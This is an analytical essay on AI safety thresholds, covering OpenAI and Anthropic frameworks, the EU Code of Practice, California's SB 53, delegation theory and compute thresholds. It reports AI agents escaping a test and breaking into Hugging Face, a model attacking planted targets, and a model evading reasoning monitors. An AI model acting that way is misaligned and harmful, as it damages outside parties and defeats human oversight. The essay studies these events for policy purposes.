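OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against people misusing a model and against a model acting harmfully on its own. To test for misuse, OpenAI gave Astra prompts that try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also added other protections, such as software that looks for signs of abuse, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

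OpenAI based its test for harmful behaviour on a real incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier evaluation. In the test, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether the models would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

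OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported a weakness in one of the safeguards, software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when testers told it to.

Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but the 1 September announcement gave Astra's scores without the pass marks. Readers can see that 91.5% is better than 59%, but not whether OpenAI would have released the model at 85%. The general standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a release depends as much on how "sufficiently" is interpreted as on the threshold itself.

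OpenAI's policy also lagged behind its model. The April 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached it, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

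In the meantime, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. Those requirements may well have been good, but outsiders could not compare them with a published Critical standard. A month later, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

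### Few thresholds contain a number

OpenAI's framework has six capability thresholds (a High and a Critical level in each of three areas), and Anthropic's policy has four. Only two of these ten depend on a number, and both numbers measure how fast AI research is moving.

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, which is a doubled rate of progress. The company would also consider the threshold met if models could replace all of its researchers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement requires AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A model can also reach this level by being a better research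 scientist than any human.

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the speed of research, is much lower than OpenAI's Critical speed, a fivefold increase. The two figures are hard to compare exactly because the companies measure progress against different baselines. But if AI tripled the pace of research at both companies, Anthropic would pass its threshold while OpenAI would not reach its Critical speed.

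OpenAI and Anthropic can set numeric thresholds for research speed because they have years of their own records for comparison. There is no similar record for an attack with a new biological weapon. The thresholds for weapons and hacking use verbal comparisons instead. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon, and adds in a footnote that the world has perhaps hundreds of them.

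Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing too fast. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but concedes that people may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like.

Anthropic's experience supports some of this caution. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety margin in testing, but in 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not confidently establish one. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold had become harder and required judgements more subjective than it would like.

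Thresholds written in words also leave room for caution, as OpenAI's early response to Astra showed. But how strict they are depends on the people who interpret them, and those people work for the company that is waiting to release the product.

### Safeguards that depend on other companies

A threshold can stay the same while the safeguards it triggers change. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

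Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide measures alone, because careless competitors might then set the pace of development. It does promise to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

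These clauses make the published thresholds less predictable than they look, because what happens when a model crosses one also depends on what competitors have done and how the company interprets their actions.

### What the law does with these documents

Companies' safety frameworks influenced the laws that now require them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers who did not want to write capability thresholds could require companies to set their own.

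The EU does this mainly through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties, while a company that hasn't signed has to show this another way.

For models with systemic risk, the Code asks a company to define risk tiers, which are capability thresholds arranged in order of danger. It must do this for at least four dangers:

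- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The company has to define the tiers by what a model can do, though it may add other measures such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the company's models have reached. The company also has to state its criteria for accepting a risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and explain why the criteria are appropriate. If it finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must reduce them before continuing.

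The Code also requires the company to forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that its existing models have reached. The forecast may be a range of dates or probabilities. OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, and it rated Astra as Critical about seven months later, at the start of September. With a forecast made in February, regulators could have known roughly how long they had to prepare. They could also have checked the company's judgement later by comparing the forecast with what happened.

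California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers its capability thresholds, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Failing to follow the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

| If the company's threshold is ... | EU, for a company that signed the Code | California, for a large developer |
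|---|---|---|
| Missing | The company breaks its commitment under the Code, and the Commission can investigate under the Act | The company violates the statute |
| Weak | The Commission can object that the tiers or criteria are not appropriate | The state has no power to reject it |
| Strict, but the company ignores it | The Commission can investigate under the Act | The company violates the statute |

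California's law can penalize companies for breaking their own safety promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company whose threshold covers only models that can cause a $1 billion cyberattack with no human help could release a model that made human attackers twice as effective without breaking its own rule. Another company might set a much stricter threshold, miss one of its own deadlines and face a penalty. But the law also requires companies to publish their promises, so journalists, researchers and customers can at least see how little a company has promised.

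Companies have already separated their legal promises from their other ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California and EU requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document, which may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's separate compliance documents serve a similar purpose. This separation is reasonable because a company may want to experiment with ambitious goals without turning each one into a legal duty. But it also means the policy reporters quote may not be the one a state attorney general can enforce.

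The EU's stronger powers depend on the Commission being willing to argue with a company about what is appropriate. The Code gives the Commission no maximum probability of harm or test score to cite. To challenge a weak tier, its officials would have to show that a model below that tier is still too dangerous, using evidence held mostly by the company. They can demand documents and test the model themselves. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times what California can seek for one violation.

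## When is it better to leave the choice to the party that knows more?

A regulator that lets a company set its own threshold benefits from the company's knowledge, but the company has an interest in a loose threshold. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s under the name "delegation". They call the party with the power to decide the principal and the better-informed party the agent. Here, the regulator is the principal and the AI company is the agent.

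### The theory in words

The economist Bengt Holmström began this research, which includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal can't see the facts that the agent sees and can't pay the agent for choosing well, so it can only list the permitted decisions and let the agent pick one. A longer list lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also lets it favor its own interests more.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström with proving in 1977 that, in a simple version of the problem, the best list of permitted choices is a single range. If the agent always leans the same way, it needs a limit only on that side. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found more generally that a single range is best if the two parties' interests are close enough. They applied the theory to a regulator facing a monopolist with private information.

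The principal could instead ask the agent for advice and keep the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that handing over control is better than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent that can only advise has a reason to exaggerate, so the principal discounts the advice and loses much of the information. Unless the conflict is extreme, keeping a veto usually hurts the principal too, because an agent that fears a veto may propose whatever it expects the principal to accept.

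### A cutoff somewhere between 0 and 4

As a made-up example, suppose a company must add safeguards once its model scores above some cutoff on a test of dangerous abilities. A higher cutoff is looser, because more models stay below it. The right cutoff, the one a fully informed regulator would choose, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 4. The company knows the right cutoff, but the regulator knows only the range. The company wants a cutoff 1 higher than the right one, a gap economists call its bias. The loss to the public is the square of the distance between the chosen cutoff and the right one, so an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1.

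If the regulator fixes the number, its best choice is the middle, 2, which gives an error between 0 and 2 and an average loss of 1.33. If the company chooses freely, the cutoff is always 1 too high and the loss is 1.00, so here the company's bias causes a smaller loss than the regulator's ignorance.

If the company chooses the cutoff but may not go above 3, the average loss is half the loss from the fixed number. When the right cutoff is below 2, the company picks the cutoff it prefers, as before, and the loss is 1. When the right cutoff is between 2 and 4, the company wants more than 3 but must choose 3, which is never more than 1 away from the right cutoff, and the average loss is 0.33. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 0.67.

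Economists call the limit of 3 a cap, because it holds the number down. In a safety rule the same limit is a floor.

According to Ball and Gao, such a limit should be the number the regulator would choose if it knew only that the company had run into the limit. In the example, the company runs into the limit when the right cutoff is between 2 and 4, so the limit should be 3, the middle of that range. A tighter limit of 2.5 raises the average loss to 0.74, and a looser one of 3.5 raises it to 0.72.

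### A more biased company

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, restate the general solution to this problem. On the scale from 0 to 4, for any bias up to 2, it is:

best limit = 4 − bias

average loss = bias² − bias³ ÷ 3

At a bias of 2, the best limit is 2. The company wants a cutoff of at least 2 whatever the right one is, so it always chooses the limit and its knowledge makes no difference. The average loss is 1.33, the same as if the regulator had fixed the number, compared with 4.00 if the company chose freely.

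| Company's bias | Regulator fixes 2 | Regulator asks for advice, then decides | Company chooses freely | Company chooses up to the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 (limit 3.5) |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 (limit 3) |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 1.13 (limit 2.5) |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.33 (limit 2) |

The advice column matters because regulators often consult companies before choosing a number. With a bias of 0.5, the company can credibly report only whether the right cutoff is below or above 1. The regulator then sets 0.5 or 2.5, the middle of the remaining range. A company whose right cutoff is exactly 1 wants 1.5, which is equally far from both, so no company gains by lying. Any finer report would tempt the company to exaggerate. Once the bias reaches 1, even this two-way report is no longer credible, and the regulator might as well not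 ask. A neutral go-between who hears the company's information and recommends a cutoff could still reduce the loss to 1.00 at that bias.

Whether to delegate depends on the company's bias relative to the regulator's uncertainty, as Dessein found. In this example, letting the company choose helps only if its bias is less than half the width of the range. Suppose the regulator hires good testers and learns that the right cutoff lies between 1 and 3. Setting the cutoff at 2 then gives an average loss of only 0.33. A bias of 1 is half the width of the new range, so letting the company choose no longer helps. Expertise inside government therefore reduces the loss directly and also weakens the case for delegation.

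A heavily biased company's knowledge can still be useful if a rule covers several thresholds at once. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that linking decisions keeps some value however large the bias. Suppose a company with a bias of 2 sets two thresholds, for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, and the two must add up to 4. The company would like both to be looser, but it can only decide which danger gets the higher number, and on that choice its interests match the regulator's. The average loss per threshold falls from 1.33 to 0.67.

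Letting a company loosen one threshold in return for tightening another works only if the company's bias is equally strong on both. Few governments would let a company loosen its rule on biological weapons in return for tightening another rule, so this approach may be more useful for thresholds within one area of danger than across areas.

### When each company fears the other

So far the company's bias has been a fixed number, but how much a company wants a looser threshold may depend on what its rivals do. The table gives made-up profits for two companies, A and B, that can each keep a strict threshold or loosen it.

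| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 2 |
| **A loosens** | A earns 2, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Neither company wants to loosen first. If B stays strict, A earns 3 by staying strict and 2 by loosening. But if B loosens, A earns 0 by staying strict and 1 by loosening too. So if A thinks B is more likely than not to loosen, A earns more on average by loosening. B reasons the same way about A, and both can end up earning 1 instead of 3.

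A floor that forbids the loose threshold leaves only the top left cell, where each company earns 3, and neither has to guess what the other will do. Companies in this position have a reason to ask for the floor. But the floor has to cover both of them. If B operates where the rule doesn't apply and loosens its threshold, A earns 0. The floor then leaves A worse off, because A can't loosen its own threshold in response.

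If the table were changed so that a company earned 4, rather than 2, by loosening while its rival stayed strict, loosening would be its better choice whatever the rival did. Reliable news that the rival was staying strict would then no longer be enough to keep both companies strict, as it would be in the original table. Only an enforced rule or the threat of later retaliation would keep them strict.

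Which table fits AI depends partly on how dangerous the technology is to the companies themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the first table, and both firms prefer restraint.

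In one example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival, which races regardless, catches up. Slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit rate, while continuing to race earns 0.3448. The difference is under 2%, but it is enough to keep the leader from slowing down alone. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

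Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses from a disaster. A company that ignores harm to everyone else would accept more danger than the public would, so even if restraint suits both companies, the threshold may still be too loose.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people loosen safety standards in response to rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps rather than 1, but it raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

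Participants made unsafe choices about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, done after the planned tests found nothing, they were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

The game also made unsafe development tempting by design. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the game for AI players, reports that against a safe opponent an unsafe choice paid 2.4 and a safe choice paid 1.0. Against an unsafe opponent, an unsafe choice paid 2.0 and a safe choice paid 0.6. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people react to a race, but not about whether AI companies are in this kind of race. More rivals may make matters worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes theoretical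 work in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

### Errors that are not equally bad

In the example, a cutoff that is 1 too high is as bad as one that is 1 too low. This is hard to defend for AI, because a threshold that is too strict delays a product and any benefits it would have had, while one that is too loose might help somebody release a pathogen, which nobody can reverse.

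Suppose an error on the loose side does four times as much harm as an equal error on the strict side. With a bias of 1, free choice gives a loss of 4.00. The best fixed number drops from 2 to 1.33, with a loss of 2.37. The best limit drops from 3 to 2, with a loss of 2.00, so letting the company choose still helps a little. If loose errors do nine times as much harm, the best limit is 1. The company then always chooses the limit, so its knowledge doesn't help, even though its bias has not changed.

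A regulator that fears catastrophe should therefore leave companies less discretion than the simple example suggests. For the same reason, it should set any fixed number more strictly, so this argument does not support companies that complain that fixed numbers are too strict.

### Limits that somebody has to enforce

The limit works only if both sides keep to it, but either may be tempted to break it. Suppose the limit is 3, the bias is 1, and the company picks 2.5. The regulator can now work out that the right cutoff is 1.5 and would like to tighten the rule to match. A company that expects this will not reveal what it knows. The regulator is then back to asking for advice, which is useless at a bias of 1, and the loss rises from 0.67 to 1.33. To benefit from a company's knowledge, a regulator has to promise to leave some of the company's choices alone, even when they look too loose.

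*Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies a principal that can only partly bind itself, including one that keeps its word because it will deal with the same agent again. It finds that when the agent's bias is small, the best arrangement is still to let the agent choose anything below a limit. This is somewhat reassuring for AI rules, since regulators deal with the same few developers year after year.

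Limits on a company's choice work less well when violations are hard to detect. If a company with a bias of 2 could ignore the limit half the time without anyone noticing, the average loss would be 2.67, twice what it is with full enforcement. Weak enforcement also undermines a fixed number in the same way, so it is a reason to limit things that outsiders can check, rather than to give companies free choice. For example, an official can check a count of floating-point operations against a company's records more easily than a judgement that a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon.

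### Companies that differ, or don't know

One rule usually has to cover several companies. Suppose the regulator can't tell whether a company's bias is 1 or 2. If it sets the limit at 3 and the bias turns out to be 2, the average loss is 1.75, worse than if it had fixed the number at 2. If it sets the limit at 2 and the bias turns out to be 1, the average loss is 1.00, compared with 0.67 under a limit of 3. The second mistake is smaller. If both biases are equally likely, the best single limit is about 2.4, closer to the best limit for the more biased company. Competition can create this uncertainty, since a company's bias may jump when a rival loosens its threshold.

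The regulator may not know how likely each cutoff is to be the right one. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges rules by their worst case instead of their average. It finds that, if the rule can't use chance, the regulator should let the agent choose freely when the agent's bias is at most half the range, and otherwise fix the middle number. In the example, with a bias of 1, free choice never loses more than 1, while a cutoff fixed at 2 loses 4 if the right cutoff is 0 or 4. The limit of 3 also never loses more than 1, so a regulator who cares about the worst case loses nothing by adding it.

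The best rule that He and colleagues find has a default that is always available, a gap just above it, and then a range of looser choices whose ends the principal sets partly at random. Regulators are unlikely to set limits at random, but the gap is practical. A company can leave the default only for a much looser threshold, so a small bias is not enough to make it move.

Gaps between the allowed thresholds can help for another reason. AI thresholds often come in steps, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. Suppose the right cutoff is always a whole number and companies may choose only whole numbers. A company that prefers a cutoff 0.4 above the right one will still choose the right one, because it is closer to the company's preference than the next number up. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found that when the number of possible situations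 is finite, the usual rule that a more biased agent should get less freedom can fail for small changes in bias.

The weakest assumption may be that the company knows the right cutoff. If it knows no more than the regulator, it aims for 3, the middle of the range plus its bias, and the average loss is 2.33, worse than under any other arrangement in the example at that bias. Companies have to spend money to find out what their models can do, and Ball and Gao show that freedom to choose gives them a reason to spend it. A company that must accept a fixed number whatever its tests show has little to gain from better tests. Ball and Gao also find cases in which the principal should prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because it is easier to design a list of permitted choices that makes the biased agent gather information. This incentive to investigate is the best argument for leaving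 companies some choice even where regulators could pick a reasonable number themselves.

### The facts that would decide it for AI

The example reduces to one test. Let *k* be the cost of an error on the loose side divided by the cost of an equal error on the strict side. Under a single limit, a well-informed company's freedom to choose has value only if:

bias × (1 + √*k*) < width of the regulator's uncertainty

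The bias must be under half the width when *k* is 1, under a quarter when *k* is 9, and under an eleventh when *k* is 100. Nobody can yet give values for *k*, the bias or the width for AI, but there is evidence on each.

The width depends on the type of threshold. It is smaller for a coverage test than for a release limit, and the record shows whether lawmakers' coverage tests have caught the right models. For a release limit on cyberattacks, the width is large because even the companies disagree about what to measure. A large width favours delegation, but *k* is also likely to be highest for release limits.

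Bias is harder to observe, because nobody knows the right cutoff. Useful signs of it are that companies loosen their rules after a rival does, or that outside experts would have chosen a different cutoff from the same test results. OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that take rivals' behaviour into account, which suggests that their bias is not constant.

The answer also depends on whether companies know more than regulators. They probably do about what their models can do in a cyberattack, since they run the tests. This is less clear for biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues had little evidence to work with. For nuclear weapons, the government probably knows more because it holds the classified information, so leaving the choice to the party that knows more would mean leaving it to the government.

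## Do fixed numbers catch the models that matter?

A compute threshold covers the right models only if the models that take the most computation to train are also the ones that need watching. That was roughly true when lawmakers chose the numbers, but it is less true now because developers have learned to train very capable models with less computation. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below California's threshold.

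### Why lawmakers count computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that computation is the best available first filter for general-purpose models. They start from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and how well it predicts data it hasn't seen. More computation gives better predictions, and better predictions tend to come with more abilities. A more able model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it. Each of these links holds only on average, and Heim and Koessler call computation a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk.

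Computation has large practical advantages, though. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while testing for dangerous abilities requires a trained model and counting users has to wait until after release.

Outsiders can also check how much computation a developer used. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it can confirm this without disclosing anything about the model's design. Because computation costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies without a separate rule about company size.

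If the model design and training method stay the same, a company that uses less computation to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, which is partly what the regulator wanted.

Heim and Koessler want the filter only to show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend money on studying them. Regulators could attach some precautionary safeguards to the number, as long as companies can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Tests of what a model can do should determine the final safeguards, as Koessler and colleagues also recommend.

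### How a fixed number drifts

Heim and Koessler also described the main weakness. Developers keep finding better training methods, so a given ability takes less computation every year. Suppose the amount falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs to train today would then take, in two years,

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

California's threshold would no longer catch a model with that ability, and the EU's would only just catch it. In two years, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁶ today. California's threshold would in effect be nine times looser, though no legislature had voted to change it.

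The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. The table compares a threefold yearly improvement with a ninefold one, which is equivalent to two years of progress at the slower rate.

| Years from now | Computation needed, improving 3× a year | Computation needed, improving 9× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

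A regulator that lowered a threshold tenfold to compensate would gain about 25 months at the slower rate and less than 13 at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOPs when California enacted its law in September 2025 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁵ by December 2026.

Recent evidence suggests that threefold is too slow for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict a fixed set of its own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so the figures don't give a rate for better methods alone, and the faster trend covers less than a year. But one of Anthropic's founders attributes much of the recent progress to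 better algorithms rather than more computation, and he expects AI to speed this up as it takes over more of the research. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought the drift might be gradual.

Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise thresholds. Regulators may learn from experience that most models just above the threshold are harmless. As computation gets cheaper, smaller companies cross the threshold, and each one brings added costs for both the company and the regulator. Society also adapts, for instance by fixing the software flaws that older models could exploit.

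Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to catch every model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it has to fall, because the pathogen is no less deadly when newer models appear. If they want to catch the most advanced current models, whose abilities nobody has studied yet, it has to rise with the size of the largest training runs. The EU's legal definition fits the second purpose because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, while California's law fits the first because it is about catastrophic harm. On that reading, the EU's 10²⁵ should be rising and California's 10²⁶ should be falling, but neither has changed.

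### Too many models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. For comparison, it gives April 2025 estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
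| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning projected that the total computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training computation between larger and smaller models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

These forecasts weaken the proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The change would halve the number of models covered in 2028, but the remaining 81 would still be more than twice the number the current threshold covered in April 2025. The Commission would face the same decision again after a few years.

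The forecast may be too high for the EU, because it includes models that their developers never offer in Europe and image or video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It may also be too low, because Epoch AI's database leaves out obscure models, and some companies that modify a model take on duties for the result. A bigger concern is that the method assumes developers will keep using computation as they did up to 2023. If they now get similar results from smaller runs, fewer models will cross either threshold, and some of those that fall short will be very capable.

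Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that such a rule would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would let a regulator plan its staffing. But a company would have to know the size of the largest run, and developers usually keep those totals secret. A model could also escape coverage because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the model was no safer than before. A moving threshold is therefore much better for studying the newest models than for catching a particular danger.

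Since missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a harmless one, the evidence on missed models deserves more weight.

### Too few models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimated the computation used to train Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and some much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thought the issue too important to keep secret.

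In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that McCandlish had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had earlier guessed that one generation of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶, and now worked through what a total four times smaller would imply. Outside counts of the models above a threshold depend on estimates of this kind, so they may be wrong by similar factors.

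California's law probably still covers Anthropic as a company. The National Law Review explains that the statute defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a single model above 10²⁶ operations, which would include Anthropic if Nesov's guess is right. But the duty to publish a report on release applies only to frontier models, so a company covered by the law can be exempt from reporting on most of its releases, as Anthropic would be for any Claude model below the threshold.

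When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains models more efficiently, though he concedes the company can't see other developers' totals. His statement is also good publicity for Anthropic's efficiency. Still, a company that asks for a rule covering more of its own AI models isn't acting like the biased agent in the economists' models, so its recommendation on this question deserves some trust.

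The proposal also avoids much of the problem of covering too many models. Heim and Koessler valued a high compute threshold partly because it spared small companies. If a separate revenue test already does that, as in California, lowering the compute threshold mostly adds models from firms that can afford the paperwork. But the revenue test also leaves out small companies with dangerous models. The California legislature warned in SB 53's findings (archived by AGORA) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

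McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of a single training run. He did not argue that a lower threshold would be enough.

Smaller training runs are a problem for international agreements too. Some proposals would have governments monitor every large computing cluster, on the assumption that nobody could train a dangerous model elsewhere. On LessWrong, backslashN worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train one, or might be already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. Both inputs are guesses, and at the rates in the first table even a correct figure would soon be out of date.

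### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's broader 2024 bill, SB 1047.

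McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone. He may be right, but outsiders cannot easily check. Developers rarely publish their training compute totals, and McCandlish said Anthropic does not know its competitors' totals.

The law's definition of harm was probably enough to exclude the incident on its own. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", and the statute gives that term four meanings:

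- harm from a catastrophic risk, with its bar of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

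A break-in at a software company that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage doesn't meet the first three, however much computation went into the model. Lawyers could argue about the fourth, since it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and on what the test was meant to provoke. If the model was also below the 10²⁶ compute threshold, the law excluded the incident for two separate reasons, and lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would have removed only one of them.

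The incident also shows that lawmakers don't need a proxy such as computation for every reporting rule. They count computation because they have to decide which models to watch before anything has gone wrong. Once an AI system has broken into another company, the break-in itself can trigger the duty to report, whatever the system's size.

On 18 November 2026, California published a review of its AI safety laws by its Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts. The review recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature acts on this advice, coverage would depend less on the compute threshold. The other recommendations, as listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include broader incident reporting, independent testing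 throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The governor's office linked them to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

The Department of Technology separately reviews the definition of a frontier model each year. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, its recommendations must reflect changes in technology and widely accepted international standards. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is an obvious candidate for such a standard.

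### Can companies game a compute threshold?

The simplest way to game a threshold is to stop just short of it. A developer that planned a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs could cut it to slightly under 10²⁶ and lose a third of its computation. If training methods improve threefold a year, the developer could make up the loss by waiting four to five months. A developer that planned 10²⁷ would have to wait about two years. Staying under the threshold therefore delays companies near it much less than companies that train the largest models.

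Anthropic has disclosed that capable models sit below California's threshold. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay under it, and its request for a lower threshold suggests it wasn't. A regulator could look for deliberate avoidance by checking whether training compute totals cluster just under 10²⁶ operations, but companies below the threshold have no duty to tell California their totals. The motive matters less to the public than it may seem, because a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations escapes the law whether or not its developer meant to avoid it.

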